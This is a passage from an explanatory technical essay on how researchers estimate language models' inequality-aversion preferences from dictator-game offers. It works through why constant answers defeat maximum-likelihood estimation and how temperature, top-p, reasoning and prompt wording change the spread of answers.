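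The last candidate explanation is post-training. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and behave like an assistant, and this second stage seems to narrow the range of answers. Jang and colleagues asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions to produce answers with specified probabilities, then scored the mismatch between those probabilities and the models' answers from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The average rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for a Llama model, from 0.20 to 0.45 for a Mistral model and from 0.20 to 0.54 for a Qwen model. In OLMo 2, whose developer has released a version from every stage of training, the mismatch rose from each stage to the next. Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase, since a Qwen model trained further on code, but not on instructions, had a slightly smaller mismatch than its base model.

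*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models write much less varied stories than their base models do. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the loss of variety through 13 versions of Olmo 3 and located it in the model's weights, not in reasoning before answering. The same training method narrowed the answers by different amounts depending on the data. Suchecki and Florès consider post-training a plausible reason for the uniform answers they saw, but rightly caution that earlier findings don't establish it as the cause.

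Narrowing can explain why a model repeats an answer, but not why Gemma 3's answer is zero. The other models that Cook and colleagues tested are assistants too, and most of them made offers closer to half. Post-training also doesn't rule out the other explanations, because it could be how Gemma 3 acquired a strong preference or a stock response. The direct test is to give the same dictator prompts to Gemma 3's base version, with sampling on. If its offers were spread out but mostly low, post-training probably sharpened an existing tendency. If they clustered around half, post-training moved them to zero.

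## Why constant answers defeat the estimation of preference parameters

Gemma 3 offered nothing in all 120 of its dictator games, so Cook and colleagues could not estimate its aversion to inequality. School algebra shows why identical offers make this impossible. It also gives reason to doubt the estimates they reported for other models, because their method infers the strength of a preference from the offers that differ from a model's usual one.

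### The utility function and its likelihood

Let p be the share of the pot that Player A offers to Player B, so that A keeps 1 − p. Cook and colleagues give an offer the value

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is A's own money. The second, weighted by α, is a penalty for keeping more than B gets. The gap between the two shares is 1 − 2p, and "max" makes the penalty zero when A is not ahead. The third, weighted by β, is a penalty for ending up with less than B. For a player with α = 0.2, offering nothing is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, offering 30% is worth 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62, and an even split is worth 0.5.

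The function comes from Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), which uses the letters the other way round, with α as the weight on being behind and β as the weight on being ahead. Anyone comparing the two papers has to swap the letters.

To allow for offers that vary, Cook and colleagues add a random shock, multiplied by a number λ, to the value of each offer. The player takes whichever offer has the highest total. They draw the shocks from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the chance of each offer then has a simple form:

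P(p) = exp(v(p)/λ) / Σ_i exp(v(i)/λ)

The sum runs over eleven offers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This is the softmax formula again, with values in place of logits and λ in place of temperature. But λ is part of the economist's description of the answers, not a software setting. It absorbs whatever the utility function doesn't explain. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, offered about 1% as an adviser and 44% when told "You are Player A", and pooling those prompts in one fit means treating the difference as random.

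The likelihood of a set of offers is the product of their probabilities. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the α, β and λ that maximize this product.

### What 120 zeros establish

For offers up to one half, the utility function simplifies to

v(p) = (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p

which is a straight line. Giving away one more point of the pot costs A one point of money and narrows the gap by two, so the slope is 2α − 1. Above one half, the slope is −(1 + 2β), which is negative for any β of zero or more.

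If α is below 1/2, the line falls all the way, so zero is the best offer. If α is above 1/2, the line rises until the even split and then falls, so one half is best. At exactly 1/2, every offer from zero to one half is equally good.

Gemma 3's zeros therefore fit an α of 0.4, but also an α of 0, or a negative α, which would describe a player who enjoys being ahead. The shock can make any of these players stray from zero, but a smaller λ makes straying rarer. The following table gives the chance that a player offers zero in 120 independent games, with β set to 0:

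| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4 | practically 0 | practically 0 | over 99.99% |
| α = 0 | practically 0 | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| α = −2 | 44% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The percentages in every row approach 100% as λ shrinks. No combination of parameters fits best, because a slightly smaller λ always fits slightly better. In the limit, every α below 1/2 fits perfectly, so the data give a range for α but no estimate within it. Every β of zero or more also fits perfectly, because a player who never offers more than half never shows how much she minds having less than the other player.

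Cook and colleagues report their parameters as natural logarithms, and they infer from the zeros that Gemma 3's log α is far below zero. The zeros alone don't support "far", because they show only that α is below 1/2. Its log could be anything below −0.69, or undefined if α is zero or negative.

Most people are probably on the same side of that line. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, combined 85 estimates from 26 articles and found an average weight on being ahead of 0.290. If a player with exactly that weight followed the utility function without any shocks, she would also offer zero 120 times out of 120. Gemma 3's answers don't show that it cares less about the other player than she does. (Real dictators give away more than this, but they differ from one another, and an average weight hides those who are well above 1/2.)

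The stronger inference would need a value for λ from another source. If we borrow 0.34, the value that Cook and colleagues' table implies for Mistral v0.3, and keep β at 0, a player with α = 0 offers zero in only 27% of games. The figure rises to 96% with α = −5 and to over 99.99% with α = −20. A lower α always fits constant zeros better, so fixing λ gives only a direction for α, not an estimate. If α has to be positive, as taking its log requires, the fit pushes α towards zero and log α towards minus infinity. Gemma 3's answers don't show that 0.34 is the right λ to borrow, and no positive α combined with that λ could plausibly produce 120 zeros in a row.

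### Constant even splits and constant offers in between

A model that always offered exactly half would cause the same problem for values of α above 1/2. Any such value, whether 0.51 or 50, would fit its answers perfectly as λ shrank.

We can't tell from a hundred even splits which of these very different preferences a player has. A player with α = 0.51 barely prefers to share, and would stop if giving became slightly more expensive. A player whose weight on being ahead is 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead, even if nobody else received it. Fehr and Schmidt thought this so implausible that they ruled out weights of 1 or more.

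An unvarying offer of 30% would cause a different problem. A straight line has its highest point at one end, so no values of α and β can make 0.3 the single best offer. Maximum likelihood would instead make β enormous to rule out offers above half, then spread the probability over everything from 0 to 0.5, tilted slightly upwards so that the average came to 0.3. This best fit gives the offer of 0.3 a probability of only about 17%, so a model that always made the same offer would look like one that was choosing almost at random.

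Fehr and Schmidt knew about this weakness. They cite an experiment in which about 60% of human dictators gave something between nothing and half, which their function can't explain without shocks. They propose letting the penalty for being ahead follow a curve instead of a straight line. An offer of 0.3 could then be the best one, but a constant answer of 0.3 still wouldn't be enough to estimate how sharply the penalty curves.

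### What the scatter says about the "fair" models

If constant even splits constrain the parameters so little, the estimates for the models that usually share must come from offers other than one half. For Mistral v0.3, for example, Cook and colleagues' table lists the logs of α, β and λ as 0.596, 0.506 and −1.087, which correspond to α = 1.81, β = 1.66 and λ = 0.34.

The softmax formula then says how often this fitted player makes each offer compared with an even split:

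P(0.4)/P(0.5) = exp(−0.1(2α − 1)/λ) = exp(−0.78) = 0.46

P(0.6)/P(0.5) = exp(−0.1(1 + 2β)/λ) = exp(−1.28) = 0.28

Each further step away from one half multiplies the ratio by the same factor. The eleven ratios, including 1 for the even split, sum to 2.21, so the chance of an even split is 1/2.21, or about 0.45. The fitted player offers 40% of the pot in 21% of games and 60% in 13%.

Cook and colleagues describe λ as "quite small" and say it isn't the main factor behind the models' behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with this row. Without the shock, the player would always split evenly, but with it she makes some other offer more than half the time. The shock has a standard deviation of about 1.28λ, or 0.43, while lowering her offer from 50% to 40% reduces her utility by only 0.26. Her preferences still matter a lot, since under pure noise she would make each offer, including the even split,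 about 9% of the time.

Some of the scatter may come from rounding rather than from Mistral. Its average offers were between 44% and 49%, so 45% could well be a common answer, and 45% is halfway between two points on the grid. A model that always offered 45% would be recorded as always offering 40% or always offering 50%, depending on how the analyst rounds. Rounding can also hide real variation, because offers of 1% and 4% both become zero.

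A more serious problem is that the probabilities depend on only two quantities, (2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ. The offers can determine those two numbers, but there are three unknowns. For Mistral v0.3, these two sets of values fit equally well:

| | α | β | λ | (2α − 1)/λ | (1 + 2β)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues' table | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| An equivalent set | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 7.8 | 12.8 |

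Both sets of parameters give the same probability as each other for every offer, so no number of further games of the same kind could distinguish them. If β can't be negative, any α from about 0.80 upwards fits equally well, provided β and λ are adjusted to match. The size of λ on its own therefore means very little.

This happens because A's money and the gap between the players change in a fixed ratio. Until her offer reaches half the pot, each point she gives away leaves her with one less and narrows the gap by two, whatever the size of the pot. We can't tell from her offers whether she is responding strongly to a modest benefit or weakly to a large one.

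In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) address a closely related problem. They estimate how models weigh their own money, other players' money, inequality and the environment, together with "decision precision", which plays the role of 1/λ. They fix the total size of the weights because it "would otherwise be confounded with decision precision". Cook and colleagues also fix a scale, by giving A's money a weight of 1, but that isn't enough in a game where money and inequality move together. Abels and colleagues also vary how much each player earns, so that money and inequality don't always move together. In each of their games, they repeat 100 of the 500 scenarios ten times to see how much the answers vary. Still, they note that none of the fifteen choice tasks they used for comparison can identify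 all the preference parameters by itself.

The standard errors that Cook and colleagues report don't reveal the problem. The one for Mistral v0.3's log α is 0.051, which looks precise. They obtained it by bootstrapping, which means resampling the answers and refitting the model many times. Each time, the search for the best fit has to stop somewhere on the line of equally good parameter values. If every search starts from the same place, it will probably stop near the same point, and the standard error will be small even though the data don't support that point more than others on the line. The paper doesn't describe the search, so this explanation is a guess.

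The finding that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do relies on a mismatched human benchmark, and the gap looks even larger with the right one. Cook and colleagues compare their α, the weight on being ahead, with a log of −0.86 from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. But Nunnari and Pozzi use Fehr and Schmidt's notation, in which α is the weight on being behind, and −0.86 is close to the log of their average for that weight, 0.426. Their average for being ahead is 0.290, with a log of −1.24. A version from later in 2022, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, gives 0.331.

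The direction of the finding seems sound. If one half is a player's best offer, her α must be above 0.5 whatever the scale, which is more than the human average in either version. The size of the gap is less certain. Eight of the nine α values in Cook and colleagues' table are above 1 once the logs are undone, a range that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. But seven of those eight models can be fitted equally well with an α below 1. The exception is OLMo 2, for which every equivalent fit with a non-negative β has an α of about 1.5 or more.

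### Complete separation

Statisticians have known about this kind of failure for decades. It is easiest to see in logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no answer depends on some other quantity. Suppose we offer a chooser various sums for a concert ticket. She refuses $10, $20 and $30, and accepts $50, $60 and $70. A logistic regression describes her with the formula

P(accept x) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(x − c)))

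where c is the switching point, the price at which she is equally likely to accept or refuse, and k says how sharply her answers change around it. With c = 40 and k = 0.1, the probability of exactly these six answers is about 38%. With k = 1 it is 99.99%. Raising k always helps, so no finite value is best. The switching point isn't settled either, since any c between 30 and 50 works perfectly once k is large enough.

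Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, worked out when this happens. Under their condition for complete separation, as quoted in a UCLA guide, some combination of the explanatory variables "correctly allocates all observations to their group". The likelihood may then have its maximum "at infinity", according to SAS's *The LOGSELECT Procedure*, a statistical software manual. The estimate becomes finite if the answers overlap, for instance if the chooser sometimes accepts $30 and sometimes refuses $50, because her inconsistency makes it possible to estimate how steep the curve is.

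Gemma 3's case has the same structure. If we consider only offers of zero and one half, the utility function gives

P(0) = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.5 − α)/λ))

which is a logistic curve. When every answer is zero, the likelihood keeps rising as (0.5 − α)/λ grows, and it has no maximum at any finite value.

The ticket seller changed her answer, which put her switching point between $30 and $50. If she had accepted all six prices, we would know only that it was below $10. A constant answer is the worst form of the problem because it removes one end of the range as well as the estimate of k. Answers that vary can cause a milder form, in which we know both ends of the range but still can't estimate k.

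In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 choices between a sure outcome and a 50:50 gamble, framed as stock trading. The language models took the gamble when it had the higher expected value and declined it when it didn't. In three of the six test conditions, they made identical choices on every trial, and a standard model of risky choice predicted all of them correctly. Fitting that model still produced an estimate of loss aversion, the extra weight that a chooser puts on losses, but Marks and Vollberg warn that the estimate has no meaningful interpretation when choices are this close to deterministic. The one condition with a fair amount of variation gave a usable estimate of 1.007, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally.

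Deterministic decoding pushes any model towards constant answers, and its choices then show only how it ranks the options, as Buchanan and Foster point out. A researcher can still vary the terms, as with the ticket prices, to find where the ranking changes. But if a utility function explains the choices perfectly, they can't be used to estimate λ, and they determine the weights only to within a range.

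### A missing estimate is not a zero

Gemma 3's zeros are consistent with both α = 0 and α = 0.45, so they don't establish that α = 0. A player with either value would offer nothing in the ordinary game. But a player with α = 0.45 would start giving if each dollar she gave up brought the other player two, while a player with α = 0 wouldn't give up a cent to bring the other player a thousand dollars.

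Cook and colleagues were right not to enter a zero in their table. But the table covers only the models whose offers varied and omits the one that consistently kept everything, so an average taken from it would overstate how much the ten models as a group dislike being ahead. A penalised estimator, which adds a term to the likelihood that mildly favours moderate values, would give a finite estimate for Gemma 3, but with data like these the estimate would depend largely on the penalty.

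Researchers sometimes report a point value when the answers support only a limit. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's Gemma-7B, an older and smaller model than Gemma 3, play the ultimatum game for pots of 2 to 10 units. They report that it accepted any positive offer as the responder and that the weight it placed on getting less than the other player was about 0.454.

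We can check this with the same utility function, where w is the weight on being behind. A responder who accepts a share s below one half gets s − w(1 − 2s), and rejecting gets her nothing, so she accepts if s is at least w/(1 + 2w). If Gemma-7B accepted 1 unit out of 10, w can't be more than 0.125. With the reported weight of 0.454, a responder would refuse anything below 24% of the pot, including offers of 1 and 2 units out of 10. The reported weight therefore doesn't fit the reported behaviour, at least for the largest pot. When a responder accepts every offer, we can only work out an upper limit on w, not how far below that limit it is.

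Corazzini and colleagues also report a weight of about 0.542 on being ahead, based on Gemma-7B's offers of nearly half. Such offers show at most that the weight is above 0.5. They may not show even that in the ultimatum game, where a selfish proposer who fears rejection could make the same offers.

Other estimates can be computed but are too imprecise to tell us much. For Llama 4 Scout, Cook and colleagues report a log α of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.879. The usual 95% confidence interval for α then runs from about 0.46 to 14.5. This range includes both a player who would keep the whole pot and one who would give up several dollars to shrink her lead by one.

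The defensible entry for Gemma 3 is a range of α below 0.5, with β and λ unknown. This rules out a player who prefers an even split when each dollar given costs the giver a dollar, but it does not predict what Gemma 3 would do if giving were cheaper.

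## How decoding settings change the spread of answers

Raising the temperature enough can make constant answers vary. Even Gemma 3 would then sometimes offer more than zero in the dictator game, and maximum likelihood might return a finite α. Whether that α would describe a preference depends on the kind of variation the higher temperature adds.

### What the formula predicts

Take the choice between two portfolios again, with A and B as one-token labels, and suppose that the model's logits follow the utility function V = μ − βR. The log of the odds of B against A is then

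ln(P(B)/P(A)) = s(Δμ − βΔR)/T

where Δμ and ΔR are the differences in expected return and in average squared return, and s says how strongly the logits respond to value. Temperature divides everything on the right. Doubling it halves the log-odds on every menu, just as doubling the noise term λ would in a random utility model. But the model is still indifferent on the same menu, the one where Δμ = βΔR, so a researcher who varies the menus should find the same β at every temperature.

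Scatter can still help measure how far apart two options are. Suppose their logits differ by 5. At temperature 1, the weaker option comes up about once in 150 draws and has a 51% chance of never appearing in 100 draws. At temperature 2, it comes up 7.6% of the time, so 100 draws will almost certainly include it, and the researcher can multiply the observed log-odds by 2 to recover the gap, with a standard error of about 0.76. Raising the temperature further makes the estimate less precise. At temperature 5, the weaker option appears in 27% of draws, but the researcher has to multiply the log-odds and their error by 5, which raises the standard error to 1.13.

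### Early tests

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between pairs of goods at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The pairs tested its attitudes to risk, delay, food and other people's money. The average preference parameters did not differ significantly between temperatures. However, the estimates of curvature, which describes how readily a chooser swaps one good for the other, became more spread out at higher temperatures in all four areas. Invalid replies rose to 4.7% at temperature 0.5 and 9.8% at temperature 1, and the researchers analysed only the valid ones.

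This roughly matches the formula's prediction. Prices varied from task to task, so Chen and colleagues could estimate the parameters even at temperature zero. Raising the temperature made the estimates noisier but did not change their average.

In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of GPT-3.5 play eight games with one another at six temperatures from 0 to 1. The overall score stayed between 36.7 and 45.9 out of 100, and they concluded that temperature hardly mattered in most of the games.

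Scores for some individual games changed much more than the overall score. In the public goods game, players decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot, and the score is the percentage they keep. It rose from 15.3 at temperature 0 to 41.2 at temperature 1, so contributions fell from about 85% of the tokens to 59%. Five runs at temperature 1 gave scores from 25.4 to 45.7, and every score at temperature 0.6 or below was under that range, so the change is probably real. More random play would explain it, since random contributions average half the tokens, but it can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B's score went from 33.8 to 93.4. The game lasts 20 rounds and players see the earlier results, so a few unusual choices early on may have changed later ones.

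Temperature can also change a score by letting identical players act differently, as in the El Farol Bar game. Each player goes to a bar or stays home, and the bar is fun only if no more than 60% of them go. Llama's score rose from 6.7 at temperature 0 to 64.2 at temperature 1. Ten copies that always acted alike would score exactly 6.7 if they all stayed home in 16 rounds and all went in the other four. Identical players need some randomness to act differently, so the higher score doesn't imply that Llama's preference for the bar changed.

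Varying the temperature within a narrower range seems to matter less. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared temperatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in three other games and found little effect on how many steps ahead the models reasoned.

### A task with a known right answer

In these games nobody knows how much the answers should vary. Foster avoided that problem with a task that has no opponent or prizes, in which the model is instructed to choose one of two letters with a stated probability and the other the rest of the time. The task used nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%. At each temperature, Foster collected 480 valid replies per probability from each of three open-weight models, and left top-p at 1 so that only the temperature changed.

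The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model chose the named letter at temperature 1. "Immediate" means the model replied with a letter and no reasoning.

| Stated probability | Gemma 4, immediate | Qwen3.8, immediate | Nemotron 3.5, immediate | Qwen3.8, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 18 | 56 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 12 | 65 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 21 | 69 | 0 |
| 33% | 0 | 31 | 71 | 0 |
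| 50% | 75 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
| 67% | 100 | 89 | 89 | 100 |
| 75% | 100 | 89 | 89 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 89 | 90 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 97 | 89 | 100 |

Gemma 4 picked the letter with the higher probability in all 23,040 immediate answers where the two probabilities were unequal, across six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. The consistency of the 3,840 answers at temperature 1.5 implies an average logit gap of more than 10 between the two letters. A gap of 10 would produce a 75–25 split only at a temperature of about 9, but a fifth of Gemma 4's replies were already invalid at temperature 2.

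Raising the temperature appears to have helped Qwen3.8 match the stated probabilities. Foster found that the average distance between those probabilities and the actual shares fell from 17.6 percentage points at temperature 0.25 to 9.1 at temperature 1. A model that always picked the more likely letter, and picked each letter half the time when the stated probability was 50%, would have an average error of 15.4 points.

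But the table shows that the extra variety didn't closely match the requested percentages. Qwen3.8 chose the named letter more often when told to choose it 1% of the time than when told 10%, and equally often for 67%, 75% and 90%. At temperature 1.25, the total amount of variation was about right, but it was poorly distributed across the requested percentages. The model chose the less likely letter in 19.8% of replies, not far from the 17.3% that perfect performance would give, yet its error had risen slightly to 9.5.

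A single temperature can't fix this, because it divides every log-odds gap by the same number. A 67–33 split needs a gap of 0.69 and a 99–1 split needs a gap of 4.6, so one temperature can produce both only if the second gap is already 6.6 times the first before scaling.

The randomness added by a higher temperature also moves the split between two actions towards one half, even when the best split is different. In the most lopsided version of Foster's matching pennies game, the player who wants the actions to differ should pick one action 12.5% of the time. Gemma 4 picked it in 28.1% of immediate answers at temperature 0.25 and 31.7% at temperature 1.5, so it was further from the best strategy at the higher temperature.

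### One noisy model and many different people

Chen and colleagues suggest that a high temperature may produce "greater heterogeneity in the behavior of GPT". In research on people, heterogeneity usually means that different people want different things, and a hundred noisy runs of one model are not a hundred people. The variance of a group's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between people's average answers + average variance within each person's answers

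Raising the temperature adds to the variation between one respondent's repeated answers. Suppose half of a group always offers nothing and the other half always offers 50%. Their offers average 25%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. One model drawing its offers at random could match both figures. But if the researcher repeated the question, each person would make the same offer as before, while the model's new offer would be independent of its first.

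In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked three models to answer a 15-item questionnaire about exercise as if they were particular staff members at after-school programmes. Nineteen staff members had completed the questionnaire themselves. The models' answers varied more at temperature 0.5 than at 0, but in every condition they varied much less than the staff's.

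The simplest prompt contained no personal information, so the 19 simulated respondents differed only by chance. Adding a transcript of each person's interview increased the variance for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and brought the models' answers closer to the real ones. Unlike temperature, the transcripts gave the models information about how the people differed.

Nineteen people is a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues kept the temperature at or below 0.5 in the main study because higher settings had produced rambling replies in early trials. A higher temperature might have matched the human variance, but that alone wouldn't have made the simulated staff more like the real ones. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) compared four models with real respondents to a European survey on attitudes to AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest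 to individual respondents' answers, but other models sometimes came closer to the overall spread. The researchers warn that extra variation can reflect real differences between respondents, but also bias or noise from the model.

### Invalid replies and top-p

High temperatures produce invalid replies because the vocabulary is large. If 100,000 irrelevant tokens each have a logit 20 below that of the top answer, the model samples one of them 0.02% of the time at temperature 1, 14% at temperature 1.5 and 82% at temperature 2.

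The highest usable temperature differs between models. In Foster's matching pennies game, the share of valid immediate answers fell below 95% at temperature 1.25 for Nemotron, 1.5 for Qwen3.8 and 2 for Gemma 4.

Top-p can remove real choices as well as stray tokens. With two options and p = 0.9, a model that gives portfolio A a probability of 89% picks B in 11% of runs, while a model that gives A 91% never picks B. Every logit gap above about 2.2 produces a constant answer, so the researcher can't distinguish a mild preference from an overwhelming one.

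Top-p can also exaggerate the effect of a small change in temperature. With a logit gap of 3, B has a probability of 4.7% at temperature 1, and top-p removes it. At temperature 1.5 its probability is 11.9%, so if the software applies the temperature first, B now appears in about one run in eight. The usual random utility models give every option some chance, so they can't reproduce that jump. For one-token menus, a better way to avoid invalid replies is to sample only from the permitted labels and leave top-p at 1.

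### Reasoning as a decoding choice

Many models can answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning, with the same weights. In Foster's stated-probability task, reasoning reduced the spread of answers, even though every extra token is another random draw. With reasoning on, at temperature 1, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 each chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal. Nemotron chose the less likely one 46 times, compared with 1,450 times in its immediate answers. Qwen3.8's error rose from 9.1 percentage points without reasoning to 18.4 with it.

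The chains of reasoning varied but led to the same answer. Foster searched them for phrases describing the result of an imaginary coin toss or random number, and found some in 64.5% of Gemma 4's replies. Real random draws would have selected the less likely letter about 666 times in 3,840 draws. Gemma 4 never chose it, so each imagined outcome either favoured the likelier letter or had no effect on the choice.

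Unlike a lower temperature, reasoning can also change which option a model chooses most often. In the lopsided matching pennies game, Qwen3.8 picked the action called Left in 52.4% of immediate answers when it played the side that wins if the actions differ. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raised that share to 57.2%, while reasoning cut it to 1.6%. A researcher who turned reasoning on to get more careful answers would be measuring a different tendency.

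Reasoning does not always narrow the spread, either. For Gemma 4 in the same role, two answers to an identical prompt agreed 84% of the time when the model answered immediately and 75% when it reasoned first. Foster read ten of these reasoned replies. In five, the model chose Left because it gave the two players more money in total, and in the other five it chose Right, expecting the opponent to go after the large prize. This kind of variation comes from competing arguments, so it may be better evidence of how the model weighs its goals than a chance draw between two labels.

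### When a higher temperature helps

Raising the temperature is most useful when the researcher also varies the terms of the offer. Suppose that at a low temperature, a model buying concert tickets always accepts at $30 and always refuses at $50. At a higher temperature, it accepts $30 in 90% of runs and $50 in 30%. The log-odds of accepting are then 2.20 and −0.85, and a straight line between them crosses zero at about $44, the estimated switching point.

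The researcher can check this by changing the temperature again. Doubling it should halve the log-odds, giving acceptance rates of about 75% and 40%. The line should still cross zero at $44. If the switching point moves, the simple formula doesn't describe the model's choices. This could happen if the model reasons before answering, because temperature then affects which arguments it writes as well as the final token.

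Varying the terms of the choices often makes the extra scatter from a higher temperature unnecessary. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 choices among gambles, each in three different orders, at five temperatures. It estimated how reliably the choices followed expected utility, using a sensitivity parameter that works like 1/λ. The median estimate was 110 at temperature 0, 107 at 0.3, 84 at 1 and 52 at 1.5. The study could estimate sensitivity even at temperature 0 because the gambles differed.

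If sampling had been the only source of noise, GPT-4o's sensitivity should have fallen to a fifth between temperatures 0.3 and 1.5. It only halved, so much of the noise at low temperatures probably had other sources, such as the order of the options or a utility function that didn't quite fit. The statistical method may also have lowered the low-temperature estimates, since it started by assuming that sensitivity was probably between 10 and 124. The same project found no decline for Claude on a different task, but Claude's temperature setting stopped at 1, and more than half of GPT-4o's decline occurred above 1.

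Raising the temperature alone could make Gemma 3's offers of zero vary enough to produce an estimate, but that estimate would mostly reflect the temperature. In Cook and colleagues' model, Gemma 3's offers up to half the pot depend on (2α − 1)/λ. Suppose this ratio is −60 at temperature 1, so that Gemma 3 offers 10% of the pot about once in 400 games. If the scatter follows the softmax formula, the ratio becomes −40 at temperature 1.5 and −30 at temperature 2, and offers of 10% become common enough to count. An analyst who borrowed a λ of 0.1 from another language model would then report an α of −1.5 at temperature 1.5 and −1 at temperature 2, although Gemma 3 hadn't changed.

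Multiplying each ratio by its temperature gives −60 both times. This value would measure how strongly Gemma 3 favors keeping the money in this game, but, like the zeros, it is compatible with any α below 0.5.

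## How prompt design changes the spread of answers

Temperature changes how much a model's answers to a fixed prompt vary, but changing the prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero. Gemma 3 gave nothing in the ordinary dictator game, but it gave away part of the money when Cook and colleagues presented the game as a landlord's decision about a rent reduction. Such variation makes it possible to estimate the model's preferences, but the estimate can be misleading if the new prompt poses a different choice.

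### Variance within and between prompts

If a researcher repeats each of several prompts many times, the total variance of the answers is the variance between the prompts' average answers plus the average variance within each prompt. The variance of answers from a group of people splits in much the same way.

Suppose that a model dividing $100 always offers either $0 or $50, and that a researcher uses four wordings equally often.

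| Wording | Chance of offering $50 at temperature 1 | Average offer | Variance within the wording | Offer at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $45 | 225 | $50 |
| 2 | 80% | $40 | 400 | $50 |
| 3 | 60% | $30 | 600 | $50 |
| 4 | 10% | $5 | 225 | $0 |

At temperature 1, the variance within a wording averages 362.5 and the variance between the four wordings' average offers is 237.5, for a total of 600. At temperature zero, if each offer is a single token and rounding errors don't matter, the variance within each wording is zero, so the total of 468.75 is all between wordings.

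The variance between wordings has almost doubled, because greedy decoding turns a 60% chance into a certainty and a 10% chance into zero. The variance would have disappeared if wording 4 had produced $50 in 55% of runs. All four wordings would then give $50 at temperature zero, although their average offers at temperature 1 would still range from $27.50 to $45.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) used a common method to measure sampling variation and prompt variation separately. It estimated sampling variation by running one wording with ten random seeds, and prompt variation by running 30 wordings at temperature zero. Prompt variation measured at temperature zero may be well above or below what users would see with sampling on. The paper sensibly treats a model's sampling variation as undefined rather than zero if the model gives fewer than two valid replies, so a model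 that refuses to answer doesn't look perfectly stable.

The share of variance that comes from prompts also depends on what the researcher measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to sampling. For fluency, it attributed 4% to the prompt and 34% to sampling. The choice of model accounted for most of the rest.

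Percentages of variance can mislead when the total variance is small. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini 15 survey questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. On average, 17.5% of the variance in its answers was between repeated answers from the same persona. This share was highest, at 35.5%, for a question about interest in politics, even though that question had the most consistent answers, with 92% of repeated pairs identical. Nearly every persona answered "quite interested", so the total variance was very small and the few answers that changed made up a large share of it.

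### Roles, stakes and rationales

In Cook and colleagues' 120 baseline dictator-game prompts, the model's role, the size of the pot and whether the prompt asked for a rationale together explain about 89% of the variance in Mistral Small 3.1's offers. Nearly all of that comes from the role: the model offered an average of about 1% of the pot as an adviser and 44% as Player A. Sampling can therefore explain only a small part of the spread, whatever the temperature.

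Pot size hardly affected the offers. Asking for a rationale had only small effects, raising Mistral Small 3.1's offers by about 6 percentage points and lowering Llama 4 Maverick's by about 4, with no clear effect on the other models.

The three roles differ in more than wording. Only the adviser prompt states a goal for Player A, and the prompt about a pot to divide "between us" makes the user the other player, so a generous offer benefits the person the model is talking to. Mistral Small 3.1 offered the user much less than it offered the anonymous Player B, while Llama 4 Maverick offered the user more. If these differences reflect how the models treat users and strangers, averaging over the roles would hide them.

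### Disguising the game

Cook and colleagues also rewrote the dictator game as ordinary transactions, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a traveller back from Japan can exchange leftover yen at full value or offer them to an acquaintance at a discount. In another, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount, and in a third, a landlord can offer a tenant a rent reduction. If the other side refuses, the person making the offer still gets the full amount, so offering no discount always earns the most money.

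Gemma 3 answered zero in all the currency versions but gave reductions of about 12 to 13% on small rents. The two Llama 4 models also fell to zero in the currency versions. OLMo 2, which offered more than half the pot as an adviser in the ordinary game, offered a discount of about 39% on the yen when it wasn't asked for a rationale and about 17% when it was. Asking for a rationale had almost no effect on OLMo 2 in the ordinary game, so a prompt feature that has little effect in one version of a task can have a large effect in another.

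Gemma 3's zeros in the currency versions are some evidence that it doesn't need to recognize a textbook bargaining game to offer nothing. This evidence is limited because Cook and colleagues deliberately made the other party seem more distant in some of the disguises. Businesses also normally give no discount to an institutional buyer, so Gemma 3 could be following the textbook when it recognizes the game and business convention when it doesn't.

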